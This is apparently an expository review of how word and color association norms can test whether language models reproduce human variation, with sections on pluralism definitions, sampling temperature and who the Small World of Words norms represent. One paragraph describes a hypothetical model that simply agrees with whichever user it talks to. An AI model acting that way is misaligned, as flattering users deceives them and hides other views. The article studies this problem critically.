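# Word and color association norms as tests of whether language models reproduce human variation

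## What association norms are and what pluralism means for a language model

In *A Study of Association in Insanity* (1910), Kent and Rosanoff asked a thousand people for the first word that *table* brought to mind. The most common answer was *chair*, which 267 people gave. Another 76 said *wood*, 75 said *furniture* and 63 said *eat*. The counts fell quickly after that, and many words were given by only one person, including *typewriter*, *spiritualism* and *cockroaches*.

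Psychologists call tables of this kind association norms. They record how often the people in a sample gave each response to each prompt word. Similar norms for colors record the emotions or objects that people connect with colors such as red or grey. A researcher can put the same prompts to a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. By repeating the prompts many times, the researcher can compare the distribution of the model's answers with the human one. The question is whether that comparison can test a model's pluralism, meaning its capacity to reflect how people differ from one another within a culture and between cultures.

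### The free association task

In a free association task, an experimenter shows or reads out a word (the cue) and the participant gives the first word that comes to mind (the response). Kent and Rosanoff seated each person facing away from the experimenter and accepted any single word other than the cue. They left phrases out of the record and repeated those cues at the end. Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber, in *The University of South Florida Word Association, Rhyme and Word Fragment Norms*, handed out printed booklets and asked for the first word that was "meaningfully related or strongly associated" to the cue, which presumably steered people away from rhymes. De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The “Small World of Words” English word association norms*, ran the task on a website and asked for three responses instead of one, because a dominant first answer can hide the others. For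 *brewery*, 85% of first responses are *beer*, and only the later responses show what else people connect with the word. Anyone who gives these cues to a model has to decide which instructions the prompt should copy.

The basic measure is associative strength, the share of people who gave a particular response to a cue:

p(r | c) = (number of people who answered cue c with response r) ÷ (number of people who saw cue c)

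The strength of *chair* as a response to *table* in the 1910 data is therefore 267/1,000, or 0.267. The strength between two words depends on which one is the cue. In the South Florida norms, 17 of 143 people answered *ability* with *capability*, a strength of 0.119, while 35 of 124 answered *capability* with *ability*, a strength of 0.282. Across the more than 63,000 pairs for which Nelson and colleagues had strengths in both directions, the correlation between the two was only 0.29.

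Cues also differ greatly in spread, meaning how many different answers people give and how evenly responses are distributed among them. Kent and Rosanoff's thousand people gave 280 different words for *anger* and 72 for *needle*. Even when a cue has many different answers, a few of them can make up most of the responses. For *dark*, 800 of the thousand people gave one of seven words, the most common being *light* and *night*.

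The 43% figure for *read* as a response to *book* means that *read* is a stronger associate than *study*, at 5.5%. As Nelson and colleagues point out, it does not measure how strong the link is in absolute terms. They expect a second group of similar size and makeup to give *read* at about the same rate. But when they collected norms for hundreds of words a second time, the answers that only one person gave were completely different. The common responses in a norm are therefore stable, while the rarest are a sample from a much larger pool of possible responses.

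The number could also describe either of two kinds of variation, because each person answers a cue only once. A strength of 0.267 could mean that about a quarter of people would always say *chair*, or that everyone says *chair* about a quarter of the time, and the table would look the same in either case. This uncertainty matters when testing whether a model reflects differences *between people*. Kent and Rosanoff faced a similar problem when some of their participants leaned towards opposites (*soft*, *hard*) and others towards defining terms (*soft*, *easy*). The researchers had no evidence that these tendencies were lasting traits, and thought they might be accidental and passing.

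### Color versions of the task

Researchers collect color associations in several ways. In one, the participant sees a word such as *justice* and picks a color for it from a palette, so the result is a distribution over colors. In another, the participant sees a color and names the words or objects it brings to mind, much as in free association. In a third, the participant reads a color term, such as *red*, and rates how strongly it goes with each emotion on a list. A color term is a different cue from a patch of color because it can also bring to mind phrases that contain the word.

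In the rating version, one person can connect red with both anger and love, so the shares for the various emotions need not add up to one, and each emotion has its own distribution of ratings. Unlike word responses, ratings can be averaged, and an average can hide disagreement. If half the participants give a color the lowest rating for sadness and half give it the highest, the mean is the same as if everyone had chosen the middle of the scale.

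Word norms already include a few color associations, because some of the cues are color terms. Among participants in the 1910 study, 339 answered *black* with *white*, 172 with *dark* and 129 with *color*, while 17 said *mourning* and four said *death*. Most of these answers name the word's opposite or its category, which is one reason for researchers interested in emotion to ask about it directly.

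### Why psychologists collected norms

Kent and Rosanoff hoped to develop a clinical measure of disordered speech, one of the most visible signs of mental illness, by comparing patients' associations with those of ordinary people. Earlier researchers had sorted associations by logical type, such as similarity, contrast or cause. Kent and Rosanoff gave up on this method because the pair *health* and *wealth* fit any of four types, and when the two of them sorted answers independently, they disagreed on 20 to 35% of them. Instead, they compiled a table of answers for each of 100 cues and scored any new answer by the percentage of the thousand ordinary participants who had given it. Answers that no one else had given made up 6.8% of ordinary participants' responses and 26.8% of those of 247 patients.

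This scheme measures a person's typicality, or how common their answers are in the population, and treats a rare answer as a possible symptom. Kent and Rosanoff left seventeen records out of their tables because the answers were peculiar or the people who gave them were known to be eccentric. A test of pluralism uses the same sort of table for nearly the opposite purpose, because a model ought to reproduce the rare answers too. Norms that exclude unusual records therefore slightly understate the variation a model should reproduce.

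Later psychologists collected norms mainly for research on memory. Nelson and colleagues began in 1973 to find out whether rhymes or words with related meanings were better prompts for recalling a studied word. To compare the prompts fairly, they needed to know how strongly each one already brought the word to mind. At first they guessed, but they were wrong about as often as they were right. The existing norms covered only 200 words, so they collected their own, which had grown to 5,019 cues by the time they were published in 2004. Experimenters could then hold associative strength constant while they varied something else.

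De Deyne and Storms (2008) describe free association norms as a psychological gold standard against which researchers can check other measures of how close two words are in meaning. Checking a language model against norms extends that practice from pairs of words to whole distributions of answers. This extension is more interesting if associations do more than repeat the patterns of ordinary text. De Deyne and colleagues argue that they do, because people who free-associate are not trying to communicate anything. In support of this, they found that how often a word occurs as a response helps predict how quickly people judge whether it is concrete or abstract, even after controlling for how often the word occurs in film and television subtitles. Subtitle frequency added almost nothing to the prediction once they had controlled for association data.

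### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives three definitions of pluralism in a language model. It uses x for a query, y for a response and M for the model.

A model has Overton pluralism if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. For a question x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, and the model's output M(x) must equal W(x). If someone asked such a model whether to lend money to a relative, it would present the main competing views in one reply or a set of replies.

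Steerable pluralism requires a model to answer from a particular perspective when a user asks for one. Given a query x and an attribute a, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, the model's response must faithfully reflect a. A model that gives the same answer whatever perspective the user names fails this condition, even if the answer is sensible.

Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer as often as a named group of people does. For a reference population G, the condition is that for a given prompt x the model is as likely to give response y as G is. In symbols:

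P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x) for every response y

Association norms fit this last definition because the right-hand side is associative strength, with the cue as the prompt. If G is the group that Kent and Rosanoff tested, a distributionally pluralistic model responds to *table* with *chair* 26.7% of the time and with *cockroaches* once in a thousand. The human shares are the reference distribution, against which a researcher compares the model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues name two obstacles to testing for this kind of pluralism: someone has to choose the population, and for many open-ended questions nobody knows how often people give each answer. Norms provide a sample of people and a count of their answers, though researchers still have to establish whom the sample represents.

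The definition does not cover whether a match is desirable. Sorensen and colleagues think a match is valuable for simulating a population or piloting a survey, and unhelpful where behavior has to be predictable, as in customer support. They also note that a model that meets the definition will give harmful answers as often as people do. This is a problem for word norms, because six of the people Kent and Rosanoff tested answered *black* with a racial slur. A model that matched their table exactly would do so six times in a thousand.

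Norms can also help test steerable pluralism if they record who gave which answer. Nelson and colleagues report that people in Florida most often answered *apple* with *red* and *orange*, and seldom with *tree* or *pie*. They suspect this is because Florida has orange trees and few apple trees, but they had no sample from an apple-growing state for comparison. With norms from both places, a researcher could ask a model to answer as a Floridian and then as someone from an apple-growing state, and check whether its answers shifted as the norms do. A single answer would show very little, since a Floridian may also say *pie*, so the test again has to compare distributions, one for each group.

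Association norms mostly cannot test for Overton pluralism. A norm lists the answers people gave, but the idea of a reasonable answer hardly applies when participants may say anything, and *typewriter* is not an unreasonable reply to *table*. Sorensen and colleagues say that this kind of pluralism calls for long responses containing several answers, and that short answers may need another concept.

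### How a language model comes to have a distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. In an invented example that ignores all other words, a model told to free-associate and given the cue *table* might assign *chair* a probability of 0.6, *wood* 0.3 and *cloth* 0.1. The probability of a response with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Researchers can read these probabilities directly if the developer makes them available. Otherwise they can estimate them by giving the model the cue many times, starting over each time, and counting the answers.

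The counts depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how far sampling departs from the model's most probable answer. The model first computes a score z for each token and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature T of 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lowering T shifts probability toward the most likely answers. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 changes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero, the probability of *chair* approaches 1. A temperature of 2 flattens the original probabilities to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Temperature never changes the order of single-token answers. Raising it can make a model's answers more varied, but it cannot correct a model that ranks *cloth* above *wood* when people do the reverse.

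The probabilities come from training. A base model has learned only to predict text, usually from a very large collection of human writing. The training objective, called cross-entropy, penalizes the model more when it gave less probability to the token that came next. The model minimizes this penalty by matching the proportions in the data. Sorensen and colleagues explain that if many people have written a given response after a given query, the objective encourages the model to produce that response about as often as they did. These proportions reflect the people who wrote the text, who may differ from the people who took an association test.

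Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on instructions paired with good replies. A preference-tuned model, which some papers call "aligned", has been trained further towards replies that people, or another AI, prefer. In a common version of preference tuning, developers train a second model to predict human ratings and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score well. This objective does not reward the assistant for giving *chair* 26.7% of the time. If raters like *chair* best, the highest-scoring policy is to always say *chair*, unless the developers add a term to the objective that keeps the model close to its earlier probabilities.

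## Three views on what the norms can test

Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, gave the cue *beach* to the language model Qwen2.5-32B a hundred times and got *sand* every time. Only 47% of people give that response. Whether the model did well depends on what one thinks association norms are for.

On the variation view, the norms show how people differ, so the model failed because it left out everything the other 53% said. On the shared-meaning view, the norms mainly record what a word means to most speakers of a language, so the model did well because it found the most common association. On the skeptical view, neither verdict has much to do with pluralism, because the table doesn't show the differences that matter for it. Few researchers hold any of these views in a pure form, and some of the best arguments for the skeptical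 view come from people who use the norms.

### The variation view

Sorensen and colleagues argue that disagreements among raters are signal, although preference tuning usually treats them as noise by fitting a model to the average of what raters prefer. They observe that researchers often compare average answers to learn which group a model resembles. They recommend comparing whole distributions instead, since both groups and models have a distribution of answers. They also give reasons for wanting models to reflect human diversity. Many societies value the acceptance of competing perspectives for its own sake, people deliberate better when they meet a range of ideas, and reliance on the same system by many decision makers may add unfairness.

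Those reasons concern opinions and values. They extend to word associations only if people who associate differently also understand things differently. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz (2026) argues that they do. Two people can use the same word but understand the concept behind it differently, mostly without noticing, and this may explain some of their misunderstandings and disagreements. Durstewitz treats free associations as evidence of how each person understands a concept. Using the English Small World of Words norms, he converts each person's three responses into a point in a space where similar responses lie close together, and measures the distance between every pair of people. A researcher could use the same method to ask whether judges understand *punishment* differently from the people they judge.

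Agreement with the group cannot replace this kind of comparison, as some arithmetic on the 1910 data shows. A model that always answers *table* with *chair* agrees with a randomly chosen person 26.7% of the time. The chance that two randomly chosen people agree with each other is the sum of the squared strengths of all the answers:

P(agreement) = Σ_r p(r | c)²

For *table* this comes to roughly 10%. The sum can't exceed the strength of the most common answer, so a model that always gives that answer will agree with people at least as often as they agree with one another. Durstewitz found a similar pattern when he measured distances between responses. On most of the concepts he tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was closer to the average person than people were to each other. This would look like an excellent result if agreement were the only measure.

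Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, think that matching the spread of a whole population is not enough either. They want to measure conceptual diversity, which they define as variation among individuals' representations of a subject. This requires more than one answer per person, so they use an experiment in which each participant chose a color for the same word twice. If everyone has the same loose association between *optimism* and several colors, one person's two choices should differ about as much as the choices of two different people. If each person has a settled association of their own, one person's two choices should be closer together than those of two different people, and in the human data they are.

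This matters to Murthy and colleagues because other researchers have proposed using language models in place of human participants in polls, user studies and psychology experiments. Simulated participants could produce the right totals even if they were all copies of one individual. Such a model would satisfy the definition of distributional pluralism, but a psychologist could learn nothing from it about how one person differs from another. The variation view therefore has a weaker form, which requires only the right totals, and a stronger one, which also requires distinct individuals.

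*From Word to World* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes a further argument, that word associations can show how culture shapes thought because they are rooted in people's surroundings and experience. Its main example is *red*. British and Australian respondents both give general answers such as *blue* and *color*, but the British tend to think of the idiom *see red*, for anger, while Australians are more likely to mention *red tape*. A model that gives only the general answers misses something about both countries. The example is modest because it shows which stock phrase comes to mind first, not how either group feels about the color. Dai and colleagues also pool each country's answers into a single ranked list, so their test measures differences between countries but not within them.

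Two later works make the requirements stricter. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticizes an earlier method that used a separate model to simulate each part of a population, because it is hard to check that each model represents its community well. It instead starts from survey data in which the distribution of human answers to every question is known. Those data concern values, but norms provide the same kind of data for associations. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for "support preservation" as well as a close match in frequencies. The support of a distribution is the set of answers with a probability above zero, so a model should not lose answers that people give. For free association, this could mean that a model should give rare answers about as often as people do, whatever those answers are. It cannot mean reproducing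 particular rare words, because Nelson and colleagues got entirely different ones when they repeated their study.

### The shared-meaning view

The instability of rare answers can also support the opposite conclusion, that these answers are perhaps accidents and researchers should study the stable part of the norms.

Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*. They study how people and models organize semantic memory, the store of knowledge that gives words their meaning. They build a network that links each cue to its responses, weighting each link by how many people gave that response. They then delete every link that rests on a single response, so that each remaining association is "something shared among two or more people". Together with other cleaning steps, such as dropping words missing from the dictionary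 database WordNet, this cuts the human network from about 1.16 million links to about 317,000. For their purpose, the links that rest on a single response are flukes, but on the variation view they are much of what a model ought to reproduce.

Abramski and colleagues then check whether the network behaves like human memory. In experiments, people recognize *nurse* as a word faster after seeing *doctor* than after seeing *doctrine*. In the simulation, activation starts at one word and spreads along the links, with more of it following the heavier links. The network passes if *nurse* receives more activation from *doctor* than from *doctrine*, and likewise for other such pairs. The network built from human answers passed, and so did those built from the answers of three language models. These networks no longer contained rare answers, so a network can evidently pass without them. The test suits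 a researcher who wants to know whether a model connects words as English speakers generally do.

Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) have a similar aim for color in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*. They used data from participants who rated how strongly they connected concepts such as *banana* or *justice* with each of 71 colors. They require a good model to estimate the strength of association for the whole range of colors and not just the top one, to produce estimates that correlate with the *average* human rating, and to do so for abstract concepts as well as concrete ones. What they call a concept's "distribution" of associations is a distribution over colors, and averaging the ratings removes the differences between participants. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated each concept-color pair only once, at a temperature of zero, so it had no spread of answers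 to compare with the participants' ratings.

This choice makes sense for the two questions Mukherjee and colleagues want to answer. The first is whether internet text contains enough information for a learner to pick up color associations, even for ideas that nobody can see. The second, more practical question is how a designer can choose chart colors that most readers will understand, which requires a good estimate of the typical reader's associations.

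The averages are also very stable. When Mukherjee and colleagues split their participants at random into two groups, the averages of the two correlated at 0.93, after a standard correction for the smaller size of each half. That looks like strong evidence of shared meaning, but averages can be stable when individuals agree only a little. The Spearman–Brown formula, which is the source of the correction, relates the reliability R of an average over k raters to the typical correlation r between two of them:

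R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With about 50 raters per concept, an r of 0.21 is enough for an R of 0.93. The group average is therefore reliable, even though two raters may give quite different ratings. Some of that difference is probably careless use of the slider and some is real disagreement, but the formula cannot separate them.

Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, make the most general proposal, which is to evaluate language models with the norms that psychologists already have. Most benchmarks consist of tasks with right answers, such as mathematics problems. But models also write for people, and Conde and colleagues want them to share human emotions and perceptions of words. Psychologists have spent decades collecting ratings of thousands of words for qualities such as pleasantness, excitement or taste. Reusing these ratings is much cheaper than running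 new studies, and psychological theory can help explain a model's failures. For example, a model that learns only from text might do worse on words for tastes and smells because it has no body. Google's Gemma-2-9B rates *lemon* close to zero for taste, which is wrong whatever culture the raters came from.

These norms are ratings, not free associations, and Conde and colleagues treat them as averages throughout. They obtain the probability that a model gives to each point on the rating scale, but reduce this distribution to its mean because the mean agrees better with human ratings. They measure success by the correlation that psychologists use to check whether two studies of the same words agree. A model is thus treated as another study and judged by how well it reproduces the results of the others.

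### The skeptical view

The case against using norms as a target for pluralism has to be assembled from two kinds of source. Some authors reject the general idea of matching models to populations, but they write about values and opinions, not word or color associations. Others use the norms and list the weaknesses of their own data.

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, raise three objections to distributional pluralism. First, it is unclear which population a model should match: everyone in the world, a local community, experts, or marginalized people. Second, the distribution of views in any population is partly a product of inequality, so a model that copies it may copy old exclusions. Third, distributions change. The last two objections apply easily to word norms, since a model that matched the 1910 table would repeat its slurs. Ratto and colleagues conclude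 that someone has to decide whom to count and how heavily, and that statistics cannot settle the choice. They propose that designers represent people's different positions, such as patient, doctor and administrator, and show users whose views went into an answer.

Researchers who work with the norms admit that their samples are narrow. Murthy and colleagues tested models only in English, against data from participants in the United States or collected by researchers based there. Dai and colleagues cover four groups, three of them English-speaking, and treat each culture as unconnected to the others. Conde and colleagues used two sets of norms, both in English. One of Murthy and colleagues' examples shows why this is a problem for treating the norms as a target as well as for data quality. Asked for the color of *skin*, the human participants favored lighter tones, while some of the models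 gave a wider range. The wider range is an error if a model should match the reference distribution, but Murthy and colleagues describe it as doing a better job.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to the goal itself. They argue that developers should not align AI with aggregated human preferences, because people's preferences often lead to outcomes that those same people regret. Many people hold false beliefs about world poverty, and a model that faithfully reflected the public would reproduce them. Kazeev and Phan want a fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and respect for law. Above that minimum, they welcome pluralism in language conventions and in legitimate conflicts between values. Most word associations would seem to fall under this pluralism, since *sand* is neither more honest nor more accurate than *sun* as a reply to *beach*.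 Their argument therefore counts against matching the norms mainly where the norms contain slurs, stereotypes or mistakes.

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, takes a less hostile position, arguing that the value of variety in a model's answers depends on the task. Variety is needed for suggesting story ideas or representing society fairly, but a model should be consistent when it names the capital of France or refuses dangerous requests. If so, a close match with association norms describes how a model behaves on one kind of task and is not evidence of a general pluralism that would carry over to others.

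Another objection, made in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), is that tests of distributional pluralism look at a model's answers across all users, whereas each user sees only the answers to their own messages. Suppose that 60% of users hold one opinion and 40% hold another, and that a model agrees with whoever is talking to it. Its answers will split 60 to 40, matching the population, but the model will never show any user an opinion other than their own. An association test would not detect this behavior, because the prompt contains a cue and no information about what the user thinks.

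Finally, an association does not by itself show what a person values. Someone who answers *police* with *crime* might admire the police, fear them or have just watched a detective series. Durstewitz notes that free association agrees only moderately with self-reports and with measures of behavior. He adds that a cue without context can bring different concepts to mind in different people, so two participants may give different answers only because they took the word in different senses. He also raises a philosophical worry, which he traces to Wittgenstein, that words have meaning only in use, so a test without context leaves out part of what it was supposed to measure. Abramski and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite evidence that free associations correlate with stable implicit attitudes, and use the norms to look for gender stereotypes. The two positions are compatible, because a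 moderate correlation can be strong enough to find a stereotype in a large group but too weak to show what a particular person believes.

### Where the views part

Researchers can investigate much of this disagreement, starting with whom the norms represent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* requires any claim to pluralism to name the people it concerns. An unrepresentative sample is acceptable on the shared-meaning view, provided that most speakers do share the meanings being tested. The sample matters a great deal on the variation view, because a model that matches volunteers on a website has matched only those volunteers.

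Cultural tests also need cultures whose associations differ enough to measure. If people in every country associated red with the same emotions to the same degree, a model that had learned only one country's answers would match every country's norms, and no test based on those norms could distinguish it from a model that had learned about each country separately. Small differences cause a similar problem because chance variation between samples can hide them.

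Researchers also disagree over whether repeated calls to a model can stand for people. Abramski and colleagues give each cue to a model a hundred times and compare the results with the answers of a hundred participants. Rodriguez and colleagues follow the same procedure but call it a proxy for the model's distribution of likely answers. A hundred calls with the same prompt are a hundred draws from one distribution, so they resemble one person answering a hundred times with no memory of earlier answers. They can test the weaker form of the variation view, which concerns totals. To test the stronger form, researchers have to make the simulated people differ, for example with persona prompts that give each one an age, a home town and a job. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) rejects replacing participants with models and lists an "average human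 fallacy" among the mistakes behind the idea, but it accepts that models can complement human participants by simulating language.

Post-training might be the cause if a model's answers are too uniform. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that standard methods reduce distributional pluralism, and Durstewitz suggests that training on human feedback pulls answers toward the center of the population. Rodriguez and colleagues point to size, because the largest of their three models varied least. But those models came from three different developers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of training. The cause affects how to interpret a failed test. If a model lost its variety in post-training, it may once have represented well how people differ, and a developer might be able to recover that information. On the shared-meaning view, there may be nothing to recover, because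 a model that settles on the most typical answer has kept the shared meaning, which is what matters on that view.

The most important question is whether a model that matches people's associations also reflects their values. Dai and colleagues think it does, because training two models on each culture's associations also improved their answers to questions from the World Values Survey in seven of eight comparisons. This is evidence that *training* on associations can help with values, but a test of pluralism needs evidence that models which match the norms without such training also reflect people's values. Researchers could look for this by giving many models both an association test and a values survey, and checking whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other.

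## Who is represented in the word association norms

Much of the research that compares language models with human word associations uses data from one project, the Small World of Words. Psychologists at the University of Leuven in Belgium started it in Dutch in 2003, and it now collects answers in 20 languages, as Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues report in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026).

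### How the project collects answers

Each volunteer visits the project's website and reports their own age, gender, native language, education and location. They then see 14 to 18 cues, one at a time. For each cue they type three responses, or press a button if they don't know the word or can't think of another response. In the German version, which requires no registration, the same person could take part more than once.

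The website picks cues at random from those with the fewest answers so far. The target for English was 100 people per cue. Each volunteer sees only about 16 of the more than 12,000 English cues. This keeps the task short, but researchers cannot follow one person's associations across the vocabulary.

De Deyne and colleagues collected the English data between 2011 and 2018. They found volunteers through social media, e-mail and university websites, and asked only that they speak English fluently. About 62% were women, the average age was 36, and 81% were native speakers. Of all participants, 50% were American, 13% British, 11% Canadian and 5% Australian. The researchers began asking about education in 2013, so only 40% of participants answered that question. Of those, 81% had at least a bachelor's degree.

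Sources disagree about the size of this sample because De Deyne and colleagues give several totals. In their introduction, they mention more than 90,000 participants without explaining the figure. It may include people under 16, whose data they did not use. The raw dataset has 88,722 volunteers. The researchers removed 4,326 people who often typed phrases, repeated the same answer for many cues, wrote too many words that were not on an English word list, or did not know most of their cues. They then kept exactly 100 people's responses for each cue, which left 83,864 participants.

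In the last cut, where a cue had more than 100 answers, De Deyne and colleagues gave preference to fluent speakers from Australia, Canada, Ireland, Jamaica, New Zealand, Puerto Rico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Nigeria and the Philippines are not on the list, although many millions of people there speak English. They also changed British spellings to American ones. If a cue existed in both spellings, they kept only the American version, so the cleaned norms leave out everything people said in response to *colour*, *humour* and *tyre*. This makes the data easier to use, and the raw answers are still available, but the cleaned norms look more American than the original responses.

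The cleaning preserves some variation by keeping words that occur only once in the whole dataset. Some researchers remove these words, but De Deyne and colleagues see them as the normal tail of a distribution, not as unreliable answers. More than half of the different words that people gave as first responses occur only once, but they make up just 2.8% of all first responses.

### Published norms in six languages

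Small World of Words' *Research resources* offers finished datasets in six languages.

| Language | Cues | Participants | People per cue | Responses | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 12,571 | over 70,000 | 100 | about 3.8 million | 2013 |
| English | 12,218 | 83,864 | 100 | about 3.7 million | 2019 |
| Spanish (Rioplatense) | 13,546 | 61,106 | 70 | over 3.6 million | 2024 |
| Mandarin | 10,024 | 30,504 | 55 | about 1.7 million | 2024 |
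| Slovene | 1,000 | 1,396 | about 20 | about 60,000 | 2024 |
| German | 5,877 | 22,026 | 55 | 868,814 | 2026 |

The response totals are not quite comparable. Those for Dutch, English and Mandarin multiply the number of cues by the number of people per cue and by the three answers each person could give, so they include blanks where someone ran out of answers. The German total leaves blanks out. The participant count for Rioplatense, the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay, comes from *The Pandemic in Words* (Laurino, De Deyne and colleagues, 2023), and the response count comes from *The "Small World of Words" free association norms for Rioplatense Spanish* (Cabana, Zugarramurdi and colleagues, 2024). Both counts seem to describe the data before the researchers cut each cue to 70 people.

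The Slovene norms, which Vintar and Javoršek (2025) use in *The truth is no diaper*, are far smaller than the rest. They have about 20 people per cue, so each person's first response counts for about five percentage points. An answer that 5% of Slovene speakers would give first has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of not appearing among the first responses. If it is missing, a model that gives it at the right rate could appear to produce an answer that people don't give.

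For the German norms, Aeschbach and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to correct the spelling of 27,959 responses that had failed both a spell-check and a search of Wikipedia titles. They gave the model the cue and the participant's other two answers as context, and its accuracy on a test set of human corrections was 66%. This is a problem for anyone testing language models against the norms, because a model that guesses from context could easily turn an odd answer into a predictable one. A small part of the norms may therefore reflect a language model's predictions rather than people's associations. The corrections affect less than 3% of responses, though probably some of the most unusual ones. The dataset marks the corrected responses, and researchers can restore the originals.

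Most of the project's other languages have a list of cues but no published norms. In December 2025, Small World of Words' *Mapa de participantes* listed 2,381 cues for Cantonese, 1,105 for Vietnamese, 1,000 each for Hindi and Portuguese, 989 for French, 600 for Turkish, 586 for Korean, and 500 each for Arabic and Japanese. It also included a separate Spanish list of 3,617 cues. Indonesian, Italian and Russian had none. These figures count the words the project asks about, so they don't show how many people have answered.

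Other researchers have filled some of these gaps. De Deyne and colleagues mention Korean norms for 3,900 cues and Japanese norms for 2,100. The University of Salamanca collected Spanish associations to 6,739 words over 16 years. It used paper booklets, which avoided the bias towards people who are online, but all 2,305 participants were students, with an average age of 19.6.

### What the languages have in common

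Aeschbach and colleagues used the German data for a first comparison across languages. They counted how often each word occurred as a response to any cue and listed the ten most common words in each of the six languages. *Money* is on all six lists, *water* and *work* are on five, and *food* and *love* are on four. *School* is in the top ten only in German, Dutch and Slovene, *pain* only in Dutch and Rioplatense Spanish, and *cute*, *teacher* and *game* only in Mandarin.

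Aeschbach and colleagues also built a network for each language, linking each cue to any of its responses that were also cues. To compare networks of equal size, they took the 5,877 cues that people most often gave as responses in each language and sampled 55 people per cue. They left out Slovene, which had too few cues. The five remaining networks were similar in number of links, average connection strength, typical distance between words and the tendency of words to cluster. On each measure, every language was within 24% of the highest value. They conclude that free associations have a strong universal component.

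That conclusion concerns the overall shape of the networks, not the meanings of words. Swapping *red* and *white* throughout the Mandarin network would leave all four statistics unchanged, even though it would make the associations with both colors wrong. The top-ten lists do depend on meaning, but they also depend on which cues the project used. A cue list with many words about education will produce more answers of *school*, whatever the speakers think about schools. Testing whether a model reproduces the differences between German and Mandarin speakers would require comparing the speakers' answers to the same cue, which Aeschbach and colleagues leave for future work.

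### Who is missing

Of the six published languages, Mandarin is the only one outside the Indo-European family, and three of the other five are Germanic. The project's statistics page lists no language native to sub-Saharan Africa, such as Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba, even among those for which data is still being collected. Hindi is the only South Asian language listed, so Bengali, Urdu and Tamil are missing too. A test using the published norms would not detect whether a model had a poor grasp of how Bengali speakers associate words.

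The samples are also unrepresentative of the people who speak each language. Women made up 62% of volunteers in English, 71% in German and 84% in Rioplatense Spanish. Aeschbach and colleagues found that 65% of the German-language participants who reported their education had a higher education degree, compared with 33% of people over 15 in Germany and 21% of Austrians aged 25 to 64. The study was publicized broadly, including through radio interviews, newspaper articles and advertisements on public transport, but participants still had to go online and do a word task for no pay, which probably appeals most to people who enjoy reading and writing.

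The University of Melbourne's *Mapping the lexicon through a word association game* notes that word association projects collect little information about political orientation. The university's researchers have therefore begun a new study of men and women in Australia and the United States, with cues such as *freedom* and *migration* that may divide people politically. Preliminary Australian results show differences between men and women in over 20% of cases. The researchers expected some of these differences, such as those for *husband*, but not others. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a norm in which 84% of participants are women will misrepresent the population's answers to many cues.

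Researchers can correct part of this imbalance by reweighting. They calculate associative strength separately within each group g and then combine the results according to each group's share W_g of the real population:

p*(r | c) = Σ_g W_g · p_g(r | c)

This works for gender in English, because a typical cue has answers from about 38 men. It works poorly for education, because only about 40 of the 100 people per cue answered the education question, and about eight of those had no degree. Those eight would have to represent everyone without a degree, which is the majority of adults in most countries.

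Researchers may also remove different words in different languages. The Mandarin team masked 85 taboo words in the responses and deleted 19 taboo cues. In the English norms, *sex* is among the ten most frequent first responses. A model that gave sexual or obscene answers at the same rate in both languages might fit one dataset and not the other, but this mismatch would not be evidence about Chinese speakers.

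Norms also go out of date. Laurino and colleagues repeated part of the Rioplatense Spanish study during the COVID-19 pandemic and compared responses from 60 people per cue before the pandemic with responses from 60 during it. Pandemic-related cues drew a larger share of new responses than unrelated cues. For example, the cue for *isolated* gained the responses *coronavirus* and *quarantine*. The earlier participants were mostly Uruguayan and the later ones mostly Argentine, but that was also true for the unrelated cues, so it cannot easily explain the result. The English norms end in 2018, so a current model that connects *quarantine* with *covid* would score lower against them, even though most English speakers now share that association.

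### Why a language is not a culture

Pooling everyone who speaks a language hides differences between countries. If the cleaned English data have the same makeup as the original volunteers, an average cue has answers from 50 Americans, 13 Britons and five Australians. New Zealanders must be rarer, because Australians were the fourth-largest group. If 10% of Australians would give a particular answer first, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five gave it first. For an equally common answer, the chance is 25% with 13 Britons and about 0.5% with 50 Americans. Using all three of each person's responses adds more words, but they come from the same five Australians.

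Pooling responses to many cues can show whether Britons and Australians differ on average, but not reliably how they differ on one cue, such as *red*, which Dai and colleagues use to contrast the two countries. Older British norms have more people per cue. The Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus has 100 responses to each of 8,400 cues, but they date from 1968 to 1971.

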